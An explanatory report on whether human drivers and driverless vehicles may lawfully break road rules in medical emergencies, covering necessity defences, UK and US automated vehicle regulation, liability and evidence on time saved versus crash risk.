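In Germany, a driver who breaks a road rule in an emergency acts lawfully if they meet the test for justifying necessity. The test is in section 34 of the criminal code, and a matching provision covers regulatory offences such as speeding. There must be a present danger that the driver can't avert in another way, and breaking the rule must be an appropriate means of averting it. The interest the driver protects must also substantially outweigh the one they harm, taking into account how likely and how serious each danger is. A court can therefore compare a patient's high chance of dying with a small added chance of hitting a pedestrian.

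English duress of circumstances looks more at the person under pressure. In *Regina v Conway*, the Court of Appeal accepted in 1988 that it could be a defence to reckless driving, but only for someone whom circumstances had forced to drive that way to avoid death or serious injury. Later that year another case, *Regina v Martin (Colin)*, supplied the questions that courts still use. Did the driver act because of a reasonable belief, with good cause, that somebody would otherwise die or suffer serious physical injury? If so, might a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing the driver's characteristics, have done the same? (Applying the second question to a vehicle without a driver would be difficult.)

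The defence helped James Pipe on appeal, although the court didn't find that necessity had been proved. In October 2010 Pipe was watching a football match in which a 14-year-old boy badly damaged a ligament. After more than half an hour without an ambulance, Pipe set off for hospital with the boy, who was screaming in pain, and a police officer recorded the car at 106 mph. No5's *Phil Williams defends acquitted mercy dash motorist* (2012), an account from the barristers' chambers that represented Pipe, reports that magistrates rejected the defence because the injury wasn't life-threatening. The High Court held that they had applied the wrong test and quashed the conviction. It couldn't be confident that they would have convicted under the right test, and it didn't send the case back. Pipe might have found it harder to win under the German test, since the court would have had to weigh the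 boy's injured ligament against the danger Pipe's speed posed to everyone else on the road.

The defence failed for a father who drove over the alcohol limit to buy medicine for his sick daughter. *Director of Public Prosecutions v Hicks* (2002), a note from LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, reports the court's finding that either the child was in no serious danger or the medicine wouldn't have removed the danger. So the danger has to be serious, and breaking the rule has to be able to reduce it. Another LCCSA note, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Rogers* (1997), records a warning that the defence is very rarely available in driving cases.

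A written exemption can further limit the necessity defence. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Harris*, a 1994 case about police pursuit, the court held that necessity didn't apply to crossing a red light, because a regulation already specified the care that an emergency driver had to take there. The Model Penal Code has a similar restriction. A driver who doesn't meet the conditions of a written exception therefore can't count on necessity instead.

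### Why an available ambulance often defeats the defence

All three defences apply only if the driver had no reasonable alternative, and the obvious alternative is to call an ambulance. An ambulance brings treatment to the patient, and its driver is already allowed to speed. A private driver who broke the rules when they could have called one has usually put other people at risk for a benefit the patient could have had lawfully.

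English courts closely examine claims that an emergency justified breaking road rules. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ubhi*, Moses (2003) considered the case of a student whose sister had fallen in a bathroom at night and was struggling to breathe. The sister's boyfriend tried to call an ambulance but had no phone signal upstairs. He saw a telephone box downstairs but panicked and didn't use it. One taxi firm didn't answer, and another quoted a 30-minute wait. After hearing that no ambulance was coming, the student drove while well over the alcohol limit. The student pleaded guilty, but the magistrates decided against a driving ban because they accepted that the student had believed the emergency was real and that others had looked for help.

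Mr Justice Moses ordered a fresh hearing. The magistrates should have asked whether a reasonable person faced with the same facts would have seen a genuine medical emergency, accepted the boyfriend's report and made no further enquiries. Under this test, Moses thought it relevant but not decisive that the hospital had released the sister within an hour with advice and painkillers. He added that if an alternative had really existed, a driver would rarely escape a ban merely because nobody had found it. The ruling concerned the penalty, but Moses noted that the full defence depends on the same objective question.

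Sometimes the alternative to breaking a road rule is to stop and check. Casemine's *Moss v. Howdle* summarises a Scottish case in which a passenger on a motorway suddenly shouted in pain and the driver sped to the nearest service area. The passenger turned out to have cramp. The appeal court upheld the conviction in 1997 because the driver could have pulled over and asked what was wrong.

A driver can also take the patient to hospital at the legal speed, so the defence has to justify the speeding as well as the trip. The driver needs to show that obeying the limit would have left the patient in serious danger, which is difficult if speeding would have saved only a minute or two. The argument is stronger if no ambulance can come in time, or if one has failed to arrive, as in Pipe's case.

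### Does a duty to rescue ever require breaking a rule?

Necessity permits a driver to help but doesn't require it. England and most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. Germany, France and Vermont do, although the penalties differ greatly.

Under section 323c of Germany's criminal code, a person who fails to help in an accident or emergency faces up to a year in prison or a fine. The duty applies only when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected, in particular without considerable danger to the rescuer and without breaching other important duties. Article 223-6 of the French penal code punishes anyone who deliberately withholds help that they could have given, either directly or by calling for help, without risk to themselves or others. The basic maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. Section 519 of title 12 of Vermont's statutes requires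 reasonable assistance to anyone known to be exposed to grave physical harm, unless helping would be dangerous, would interfere with important duties to others, or is unnecessary because somebody else is already helping. The maximum fine is $100.

These laws could sometimes require a minor breach. If a German driver could reach an injured cyclist only by stopping where stopping is forbidden, a court would probably not treat the parking rule as an "important duty" that excuses the driver from helping, particularly as necessity would make the stop lawful. All three laws are much less likely to require a driver to speed or run a red light. Both put third parties at risk, and the French duty expressly excludes help that does so. A driver who has called an ambulance and stayed with the patient will also usually have done what the law requires.

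## Do those legal exceptions cover a vehicle that drives itself?

Mostly they don't. The exemptions for emergency vehicles apply to certain vehicles doing certain kinds of work, and a driverless taxi whose passenger has collapsed isn't one of them. Courts developed the necessity defence for people who broke a rule under the pressure of sudden danger. Nobody makes that kind of choice in a driverless taxi, because engineers decided months before the trip how every car in the fleet would behave.

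In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, began reviewing the rules for self-driving vehicles. In *Automated Vehicles*, a summary of their first consultation, they observed that society accepts that drivers act "in the heat of the moment", but that people worry more about programmers who make similar life-and-death decisions in advance.

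Unlike a frightened parent, a company has time to test a departure from the rules and ask a regulator to approve it. Because it has this time and can't plead panic, the company has a weaker claim to be forgiven afterwards. But it also has a better chance of getting permission beforehand, if some law offers it.

### Who is the driver?

Under the scheme the commissions developed, a person sitting in a car that is driving itself is not its driver. If the car might need someone to take over, that person is a "user-in-charge", who must be qualified and fit to drive but isn't responsible for how the car drives itself. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge. Instead, a licensed operator oversees its journeys, and the company that submitted the car for approval is responsible for its driving.

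*Automated Vehicles* (2022), the final report of the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, explains that when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, nobody has committed an offence. Instead, a regulator investigates. The commissions wanted the regulator to be able to warn or fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend the car's authorisation. Parliament adopted the main parts of the scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

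Necessity is a defence to a criminal charge, so it does not help a company that faces no charge. The regulator could still be lenient because of the emergency, but that would be at its discretion.

A company might still be able to rely on necessity indirectly. The commissions proposed penalties for conduct that would be a criminal offence if a human driver had done it. The company could argue that a human driver in the same emergency would have had a defence, so there was nothing to penalise. But the English test depends on the driver's beliefs and reactions, so a court would have to imagine a driver to apply it. That driver would also have a remote assistant who could call an ambulance, and the defence often fails when a real driver could have called one.

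American states have tended to name someone as the operator of a self-driving vehicle. In California, if nobody is in the driver's seat, the vehicle code treats the person who caused the automated system to engage as the operator. Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when assessing whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law. Someone could therefore plead necessity. But the Texas defence requires a reasonable belief that the act is immediately necessary to avoid imminent harm, and the engineers who wrote the software had no belief about the particular patient. A remote assistant who could see the passenger and approved the departure from the usual rules at the time would fit the defence much better.

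### Could it count as an emergency vehicle?

A British court would probably not apply the speed exemption to a driverless taxi taking a collapsed passenger to hospital. The exemption depends on a vehicle's use, so the taxi company could argue that it doesn't require a driver. But responders whose vehicles aren't ambulances need a request from an NHS ambulance service, and a company that declared its own emergency would be avoiding that check. Even if the company won, its taxi would be exempt only from speed limits. California's exemption is a worse fit because it applies to the driver of an authorised emergency vehicle showing a red lamp.

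A self-driving ambulance would have the required purpose and could carry the required lights. The requirement of due regard for safety would be harder to meet, because somebody would have to show that the software could judge at a red light whether other drivers had noticed the ambulance.

New York's recklessness test would cause a different problem, because it is hard to see how a court could find that software consciously ignored a risk. People hit by an automated ambulance might never be able to prove their case unless judges looked instead at what the company's engineers and managers knew.

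### Three questions about breaking road rules

The commissions used three practical questions in 2018 to find out when automated vehicles should be allowed, or required, to depart from road rules.

They asked whether a vehicle should ever mount the pavement, for example to avoid a child in the road or to let an ambulance pass. The existing law is inconsistent. Section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes an exception for "saving life or extinguishing fire or meeting any other like emergency". A similar offence in the Highway Act 1835, which still applies in England and Wales, has no such exception. A driver in England who mounts the pavement to save a life can therefore rely on the written exception under the 1988 Act, but only on the necessity defence under the 1835 Act.

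They also asked whether a vehicle should ever exceed the speed limit by the margin that police usually tolerate, which is 10% plus 2 mph (35 mph in a 30 mph zone). Their possible reasons included avoiding a collision, avoiding sharp braking where the limit drops, and keeping traffic flowing, but not getting a sick passenger to hospital.

The last question was whether a vehicle should ever edge forward through pedestrians who are blocking its way, at the risk of injuring anyone who doesn't move. If people know that a car will always stop, they may take advantage of it. But the commissions pointed out that a crowd might have gathered around a casualty in the road, which a human driver would probably recognise but software might not. A self-driving taxi edging through the crowd to get a patient to hospital could run over the casualty.

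The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses the 178 responses to the consultation, though not everyone answered every question.

| Departure from the rules | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 56% in favour |
| Mounting the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 52% in favour |
| Mounting the pavement to keep traffic moving | 124 | 37% in favour |
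| Exceeding the speed limit within the police tolerance | 123 | About 60 said never; a similar number said sometimes |
| Edging through pedestrians | 125 | About 60 strongly against; about 30 gave arguments in favour |

Support for mounting the pavement often came with conditions. The Confederation of Passenger Transport, a trade body for bus and coach operators, wanted to cap the speed at about 5 km/h. Brake, a road safety charity, opposed any sudden swerve onto the pavement but accepted a slow manoeuvre to let an emergency vehicle through, if the manufacturer had shown that this was safe. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80% said that automated vehicles should never mount the pavement. One person worried that deaf and blind pedestrians might not know that an emergency vehicle was coming.

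Nobody thought that automated vehicles should travel markedly faster than the limit on ordinary roads, at least for now. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) opposed even small margins, arguing that the police tolerance exists to allow for imprecise measuring equipment, not to permit speeding. The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers, could accept speeding to finish overtaking, but not at a user's request. That would rule out the obvious way for a passenger to get help in an emergency, which is to ask the vehicle to go faster.

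The RAC, a motoring organisation, got a more permissive answer when it polled 2,201 motorists, 85% of whom would let an automated vehicle exceed the speed limit in the interests of safety. But the RAC's example was overtaking quickly to avoid a collision, so the figure is poor evidence that motorists support speeding to hospital.

A robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed that "smart" roads could raise the local speed limit in exceptional circumstances, for example to let emergency vehicles travel fast. Vehicles could then go faster without breaking the limit. A highway authority would decide whether the extra speed was acceptable on that road, and would still need a way to warn people crossing it.

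Several respondents wanted a human to decide when to depart from the rules. The Metropolitan Police said that a vehicle should always obey the law and that only the user-in-charge should decide on any deviation. This might work in a private car with a healthy, licensed person in the front seat, but not in a driverless taxi, where the only person aboard may be unconscious.

By 2022 the commissions had concluded that no digital rule book could cover every situation, because nobody can predict them all. They recommended a forum where government, developers and the public could work out how road rules should apply to automated driving, and 71 of the 75 people who answered the question supported it. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, thought a precise code was possible after all. It also wanted vehicles to be allowed to depart from road rules when doing so was safe and would avoid a collision.

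### Britain's draft safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of travelling "safely and legally". Under the Act, "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a vehicle with an emergency override that breaks traffic rules could still qualify. An override that operated once in a million trips would add very little to that risk. A regulator might still object that a breach programmed by the manufacturer differs from an occasional mistake.

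Ministers must also publish safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle passes. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, proposes ten, which would make most emergency overrides difficult to approve.

Principle 1 would require vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and it specifically mentions speed limits. Principle 9 would allow vehicles to drive themselves only within their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions their makers designed them for, so a taxi couldn't leave its ODD to reach a hospital. Neither principle has an exception for emergencies or emergency vehicles.

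Principle 6 offers more support for helping a passenger. It would require vehicles to try to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, and to minimise the potential for harm when safety risks arise. A manufacturer might argue that this includes the harm from an untreated heart attack. But under the same principle, vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group, and speeding to hospital would put much of the extra risk on pedestrians and cyclists.

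Principle 8 would require vehicles to detect instructions from the emergency services and respond to them safely. A police officer could presumably wave a taxi across a solid white line. The draft doesn't settle whether an ambulance dispatcher could give a similar instruction by phone, or whether any instruction could take a vehicle outside its ODD.

The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles, so they aren't absolute bans. A manufacturer could still propose a narrow planned exception with evidence that it was safe. But the manufacturer would be asking the minister to depart from the plain wording of two principles, and the draft gives no order of priority for resolving conflicts between them.

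The department also considered a principle on passenger wellbeing but left it out. It thought other parts of the system were better suited to such risks, and pointed out that the licensed operator will have general responsibility for problems during a driverless journey. This division is sensible for most illnesses, since calling an ambulance is an operator's job. But it means that the people judging how a vehicle drives don't have to consider how its driving affects a sick passenger.

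Emergency services have had little input so far. Two of the 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence came from emergency services and police, according to the Department for Transport's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some respondents named obeying all traffic laws as a mark of careful and competent driving, the standard the Act sets.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's article *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, wrote in June that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under the older 2018 Act. Britain therefore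 still has time to add an emergency exception before driverless taxis become common.

The public might accept a limited exception for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Rural non-drivers wanted the vehicles to follow the Highway Code very closely and stick to the law "unless avoiding an accident". Rural drivers expected them to pull over for emergency vehicles and to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it. Some worried that rigid rule-following would frustrate other drivers and provoke unsafe behaviour.

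One workshop exercise was about travelling to hospital, but the study reports no finding on whether a vehicle should break a rule for a sick passenger. The study also had too few participants to measure national opinion. Participants asked what a passenger would have to do in an incident, and who would deal with an incident on a driverless bus.

### What the UN regulation adds

The UN regulation on automated driving systems measures a system against a competent and careful human driver and requires its maker to show that it is free from unreasonable risk. The Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027.

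This standard gives a manufacturer some support when obeying a rule conflicts with driving safely. A competent and careful driver will sometimes cross a solid line to get round a hazard, so a car that never did so could drive worse. An older UN resolution similarly calls on automated systems to "endeavour to safely tolerate errors" by other road users, which the Law Commissions took to mean that complying with strict rules might not be enough. If someone runs into the road, the system should try to avoid them even though they are at fault.

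But in these conflicts, breaking the rule makes the road safer, whereas speeding to hospital makes it more dangerous. To justify speeding under the UN standard, a manufacturer would have to argue that a competent and careful driver would speed in those circumstances, and the court cases on necessity offer little support for that argument.

Approval under the UN regulation doesn't settle whether an emergency override is legal either. In Britain, type approval covers whether a vehicle meets technical and safety standards, and a separate authorisation covers whether it can drive safely and legally on the roads. A vehicle could therefore meet the UN standard and still need British permission for an emergency override.

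### Making way for an ambulance, and staying away

A self-driving vehicle more often needs to break a minor rule when somebody else is giving the aid. Driverless taxis had gotten in the way of emergency responders before a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026.

In August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department reported that two stationary taxis run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise said the ambulance had room to pass. Later that week, a Cruise taxi entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was in the oncoming lane on an emergency call. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

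These cases call for different abilities. A stationary car may have to cross a line or mount a kerb at walking pace to clear a path. A car with a green light has to recognise that the fire engine may lawfully be where no other vehicle would be, and give way. Only the stationary car needs permission to break a rule, which could be narrow because the manoeuvre is slow and lights and a siren signal the ambulance's approach.

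California has focused on keeping driverless vehicles out of the way. Assembly Bill 1777, which passed in 2024 and took effect in July 2026, lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking out an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. Because there is no driver to ticket, police can also send the company a notice when one of its vehicles appears to have broken a traffic rule.

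An area-avoidance order is in effect a temporary geofence, so it adds an operating limit during an emergency. This usually helps by keeping self-driving taxis out of firefighters' way. But if the hospital is inside the area, an order meant to protect some casualties could prevent a taxi from bringing in others. The officials who issued the order would be well placed to let that taxi through because they know which streets are dangerous, but the company's remote assistant would need a quick way to reach them.

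Texas has also moved from light regulation towards prior approval. Companies now need state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, and the state can suspend it if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas requires emergency response plans that cover how responders and vehicles should interact. These plans would be a suitable place to record what a taxi does when a passenger collapses, but they can't exempt a company's vehicles from a speed limit.

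### Who would pay?

Suppose a self-driving taxi in Britain speeds to hospital with a patient and hits a cyclist. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people harmed in an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The cyclist wouldn't need to prove that anybody was at fault, so it wouldn't matter whether the emergency justified the speed. In New York, by contrast, the exemption for emergency drivers left the Granaths, an injured couple, with no claim.

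The insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. PACTS thought it hard to see how a manufacturer could escape liability after deliberately programming a vehicle to break the law. Approval from a regulator would weaken that argument, because the manufacturer could say that the law had allowed the manoeuvre. The cyclist's injuries would be the same, so there is a good case for compensating the cyclist with or without that approval.

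American law has an old precedent for making people pay for damage they cause even when their decision was right. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation*, a Minnesota case from 1910, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves threw it against the dock. The court accepted that staying was prudent but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage. The case concerned property, and courts may not extend it to injuries. Its reasoning suits an emergency override well, though, because the person who benefits from the risk is not the one who suffers the harm.

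If the taxi keeps to the speed limit and the passenger dies, the British insurance scheme probably wouldn't apply, because a heart attack isn't an accident that the vehicle caused. The family would have to sue the operator for negligence and show that it had failed to take reasonable care, and obeying the speed limit would rarely count as failing to do so. They would also have to prove that the passenger would probably have lived if the taxi had gone faster, which is difficult when the time saved is short.

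A claim would be stronger if the company had failed to do something it lawfully could have done, for example if a remote assistant ignored a call for help, waited too long to call an ambulance, or let the taxi drive past a hospital within its ODD. In the United States, the widely cited *Restatement (Second) of Torts* holds that a common carrier, such as a bus company, must give first aid to passengers it knows to be ill and look after them until others can. If courts treat robotaxi companies as common carriers, a company that could see the passenger collapse would find it hard to argue that its only duty was to drive.

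In the worst cases, a British company could also be prosecuted for corporate manslaughter. The offence requires a gross breach of a duty of care, and failings by senior managers must be a substantial part of that breach. A company whose managers approved speeding without any safety evidence would be at more risk than one whose managers kept to the limit and had a working emergency procedure.

A company therefore has a financial reason to keep its vehicles within the limits even when exceeding them would do more good. If its taxi speeds and hurts someone, the company can end up paying through its insurer. If the taxi obeys the rules and the passenger dies, the company will usually pay nothing, as long as it called for help. Companies are unlikely to ask for an emergency override, so a regulator would probably have to propose one if it would save lives on balance.

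## How much time does exceeding the speed limit save, and at what risk?

An emergency override for speed would save lives overall only if arriving sooner prevented more deaths than the extra crashes caused. For a patient whose condition is truly time-critical, the benefit of speeding far outweighs the crash risk. But speeding usually saves only two or three minutes, and a taxi without a siren might save less. The best evidence comes from ambulances, whose crews already break road rules under exemptions.

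### Fourteen minutes or three?

The largest time saving was measured in London. *Emergency versus standard response* (Rehn, Davies and colleagues, 2017) compared two identical cars from London's Air Ambulance, which sends doctors by road as well as by helicopter. One car drove the medical team to the patient with lights, siren and exemptions from traffic rules. The other made the same trip but obeyed every signal and speed limit. The median response was 14 minutes faster with the exemptions (95% confidence interval 9 to 19), a saving of 55%. *Applying traffic rule exemptions helps emergency vehicles reach patients faster* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports a sample of 40 responses over eight months.

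Other studies find much smaller time savings. *Time saved with use of emergency warning lights and sirens* timed 64 urban runs and found an average saving of three minutes. ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, reports that savings usually range from 1.7 to 3.6 minutes, but were only 43.5 seconds in Greenville, North Carolina. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* (Wham, Nicke and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,161 American stroke patients and found that the trip to hospital took 8.9 minutes with sirens and 11.6 without.

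Much of the difference is due to trip length. An ordinary response took about seven and a half minutes in the 64-run study, so no driver could have saved 14 minutes. The London figures imply an ordinary response of about 25 minutes. As a share of the trip, the savings are much closer, at 55% in London and 38.5% in the 64-run study. London traffic was also very slow, and the emergency car had a trained navigator while the other relied on satellite navigation. Wham and colleagues' comparison is less controlled than either, because the trips with and without sirens involved different patients and different routes.

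The London emergency car averaged 46 km/h, below the 48 km/h (30 mph) limit common on British city streets, while the law-abiding car averaged 20 km/h. The emergency driver may well have exceeded the limit in places, but most of the 14 minutes saved must have come from getting past queues and red lights. A driverless taxi that was allowed to speed but had no siren would still wait in those queues, so permission to use a bus lane might help its passenger more than permission to speed.

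### Crashes with sirens on

Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues (2018), in *Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk*, analysed 20.5 million ambulance runs to American emergency calls in 2016. They counted only crashes that crews recorded as delaying the ambulance, so they missed minor ones. On the way to the patient, ambulances crashed 4.6 times per 100,000 trips without lights and sirens and 5.4 times with them. On the way to hospital, the rates were 7.0 without them and 17.1 with them. After the researchers adjusted for the type of ambulance service, location, time of day and other factors, the odds of a crash with lights and sirens were 1.5 times as high on the way to the patient and 2.9 times as high on the way to hospital.

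That is about one extra crash for every 10,000 patients taken to hospital with sirens on. The study doesn't show how much of the increase came from speed, since a driver with sirens on may also cross red lights and drive on the wrong side of the road.

The evidence is mixed. *Does driving in emergency mode increase crashes?* (University of Iowa, 2018) examined Iowa crashes from 2005 to 2013 and found that ambulances and fire engines were no more likely to crash in emergency mode, while police cars were 1.3 times as likely. In Japan, ambulance crews use lights and sirens on every call but must keep to low speed limits. Norii and Nakao counted 486 ambulance crashes with injuries in 59 million dispatches over ten years, two of them fatal. These figures suggest that using sirens need not be dangerous at low speeds, although Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides ambulance speeds.

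Most people who die in ambulance crashes are outside the ambulance. In *Analysis of Ground Ambulance Crash Data From 2012 to 2018*, Graham, Thomas and colleagues (2023) found an average of 28.4 deaths a year in the United States. Of those killed, 52% were in other vehicles and 7.5% were pedestrians, cyclists or others not in a vehicle. Reports showed lights and sirens active in 28% of the fatal crashes, while ambulances in Watanabe and colleagues' data used them on more than half of journeys. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because Graham and colleagues also counted crashes during transfers and drives back to base, which crews mostly make without sirens.

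None of these counts includes the "wake effect", in which other drivers crash as traffic starts moving again after an ambulance passes. Wham and colleagues cite an estimate that such crashes are about five times as common as those directly involving an ambulance.

### What a minute is worth

Delay is most harmful in cardiac arrest. In many patients the heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood and that an electric shock can stop. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,723 Dutch patients in this state whose collapse was witnessed. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% relative fall in the probability of survival, so a 50% chance would become 47% after one more minute. The first shock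 also worked less often after longer delays. It stopped the fibrillation in 93% of patients who received it within six minutes and in 75% of those who waited more than 16.

Studies of ambulance response times give similar results. Goto, Funada and Goto (2018), in *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention*, used records of 553,426 cardiac arrests in Japan and found that the odds of surviving without serious brain damage fell by 11% for each extra minute of response time. *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* found that survival in Taipei fell by 7% a minute.

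These rates hold only for changes of a few minutes. *Timing is survival* applies a constant rate of decline in the formula S(t) = S₀ × (1 − r)^(t − t₀), where S₀ is survival at the average response time t₀ and r is the loss per minute. For the Norwegian city of Bergen, the formula gives 47.7% survival at the present average of about ten minutes and 98.5% if people called ten minutes earlier, a rate no ambulance service could achieve.

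The usual figure for severe bleeding is a 1% rise in mortality every three minutes. *Is Prehospital Time Important for the Treatment of Severely Injured Patients?* attributes it to an American study of abdominal injuries by Clarke and colleagues. Such figures are hard to confirm because doctors treat the worst cases first, so patients treated sooner may die more often even if faster treatment helps. In *Predictors of mortality available at emergency department arrival*, 54.5% of patients who got blood within 15 minutes of arrival died, against 23.7% of those who waited more than an hour.

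The drive is only part of the delay before treatment. In *Thoracic vascular injury remains the leading cause of death in traumatic haemorrhage*, patients took a median of 43 minutes to reach hospital after the alarm, then waited a median of 47 more for an emergency procedure. Among patients who bled to death, median survival ranged from 77 minutes for chest injuries to 127 for abdominal ones.

Researchers usually measure the harm from delayed stroke treatment by healthy life lost. Receiving a clot-dissolving drug one minute sooner adds an average of 1.8 days of healthy life, according to Medical Xpress' *Stroke survivors may lose month of healthy life for 15-minute delay* (2014). In some patients, doctors can also remove the clot through an artery. *Quantified health and cost effects of faster endovascular treatment* (van Voorst, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) simulated five years of follow-up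 and estimated a gain of 1.3 days for each minute saved before that procedure.

### Drive the patient or wait for the ambulance?

The cardiac arrest figures measure how long a defibrillator takes to reach the patient, and an ordinary taxi doesn't carry one. According to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes without blood flow if nobody starts CPR. A taxi 10 km from a hospital would need more than nine minutes even at 65 km/h, and a passenger travelling alone would get no chest compressions on the way. In *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest*, 17.5% of patients survived for 30 days when a bystander gave CPR, compared with 5.0% when bystanders saw the collapse but gave none.

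So unless the hospital is very close, a taxi whose passenger has no pulse should normally stop where people can get in, while the remote assistant calls an ambulance and asks bystanders to start compressions. Other help may arrive before the ambulance. Dutch dispatchers also send police, firefighters and volunteers, and 62% of the patients in Stieglis and colleagues' study got their first shock from an automated defibrillator, which people without medical training can use.

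For stab and gunshot wounds, going to hospital by private vehicle may be better than going by ambulance, because an ambulance crew often can't repair the damage. HealthLeaders reports an American analysis in which 2.2% of patients who came by private vehicle died, compared with 11.6% of those who came by ambulance. The ambulance patients had worse injuries, but after adjustment for severity, the private-vehicle patients were still 62% less likely to die.

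That is probably too favourable to private cars. *Association of Police Transport With Survival Among Patients With Penetrating Trauma* (Winter, Hynes and colleagues, 2021) studied 3,313 patients in Philadelphia, where police also drive wounded people to hospital. For similar injuries, 24-hour mortality was similar by police car and ambulance. *Prehospital transportation of severe penetrating trauma victims in Sweden* found no clear difference either, though police had carried only about ten of its patients. In a German study, *Effect of private versus emergency medical systems transportation in trauma patients*, almost all the injuries were blunt, such as those from falls and crashes. Of the patients who came by private transport, 5.0% died, compared with the 5.9% expected from the severity of their injuries alone.

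A passenger who has been stabbed should therefore probably stay in the taxi and be driven to hospital if a suitable one is near. But these studies compared types of vehicle, not speeds, so they don't show that the taxi should exceed the limit.

Stroke patients also need a hospital, unless the area has a specially equipped stroke ambulance. Wham and colleagues found that patients whose ambulances used sirens got a brain scan in about half the time, 10 minutes instead of 20. They didn't get clot-dissolving drugs or clot removal any sooner after arrival, and they left hospital in no better condition. This is weaker evidence against hurrying than it seems, because the team measured treatment times from the hospital door. A patient who arrived 2.7 minutes earlier would still have been treated about that much earlier. A gain of a few days of healthy life per patient would also be too small to show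 up in data on where the 3,161 patients went after hospital.

The same study found that warning the hospital in advance was associated with a 31% shorter wait for the scan. A remote assistant could phone ahead without exceeding any limit.

### How danger rises with speed

The power model is the standard description of how speed affects danger. Nilsson published its best-known form in 2004. If the average speed on a road changes from V₀ to V₁, the number of fatal crashes is multiplied by (V₁/V₀)⁴, so a 10% rise in speed means about 46% more fatal crashes. The exponent is 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone and 2 for all crashes with injuries.

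Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, tested the power model on studies published after 2000 and found that deaths and injury crashes rise more steeply with speed than earlier estimates had suggested. Their best estimates of the exponents are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. An exponential model fitted about as well. It multiplies deaths by e^(0.08 × the change in km/h), so the effect depends on the number of km/h added rather than the percentage increase.

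Both models describe what happens when a new speed limit or a speed camera changes the speed of all the traffic on a road. A taxi doing 65 km/h among cars doing 50 is different because it has to overtake, and because people crossing the road may judge the gap by the speed they're used to. Elvik (2014), in *Speed and road safety*, reviewed studies showing that a wider spread of speeds raises the risk of crashes, but concluded that nobody could yet model the relationship mathematically.

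Some evidence about individual speeders comes from three Australian studies, which compared the speeds of cars that had crashed with those of other cars. Hauer objected that the studies hadn't controlled for what kind of person was driving, and that their statistical method could overstate the risk. Elvik and colleagues accepted both points and reanalysed the data. The curve for individual drivers had the same shape as the curve for whole roads and was perhaps slightly less steep. The fourth power is therefore a reasonable guess for a lone speeding car with a human driver.

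The added risk from speeding is much less certain for an automated car, which depends heavily on modern safety systems. Elvik and colleagues suggest that such systems may make speed matter more, because a car with emergency braking might just avoid a crash at 50 km/h that it can't avoid at 55.

### Ten kilometres at 65 instead of 50

At a steady 50 km/h, a 10 km trip takes 12 minutes. At 65 km/h it takes about 9.2 minutes, saving about 2.8. Since 65 is 1.3 times 50, under the fourth-power rule the risk of a fatal crash rises by a factor of 1.3⁴, or about 2.9.

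Converting that into deaths requires a base rate. Dividing Graham and colleagues' 28.4 deaths a year by Watanabe and colleagues' 20.5 million runs gives about 1.4 deaths per million runs. This rate is rough and probably too high, because the deaths cover ambulance journeys of every kind, while the runs cover only emergency calls in one database. But the National Safety Council's *Emergency Vehicles* counts 47 deaths in ambulance crashes in 2024, which would raise the rate by about two-thirds if the number of runs had stayed the same. The calculation here assumes that the 10 km trip at 50 km/h carries a risk of 1.4 deaths per million trips.

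| Model | Deaths multiplied by | Added deaths per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth power | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Power of 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Exponential | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Suppose the vehicle is carrying a defibrillator to somebody in ventricular fibrillation and no other help can get there first. If the patient has a 50% chance of survival with the faster trip, the chance with the slower one is about 42% at Stieglis and colleagues' rate. Over a million such trips, speeding would save about 79,000 patients and kill three to five people. Even if the chance with the faster trip were only 10%, which may be more realistic after such a long wait, speeding would save about 16,000 patients.

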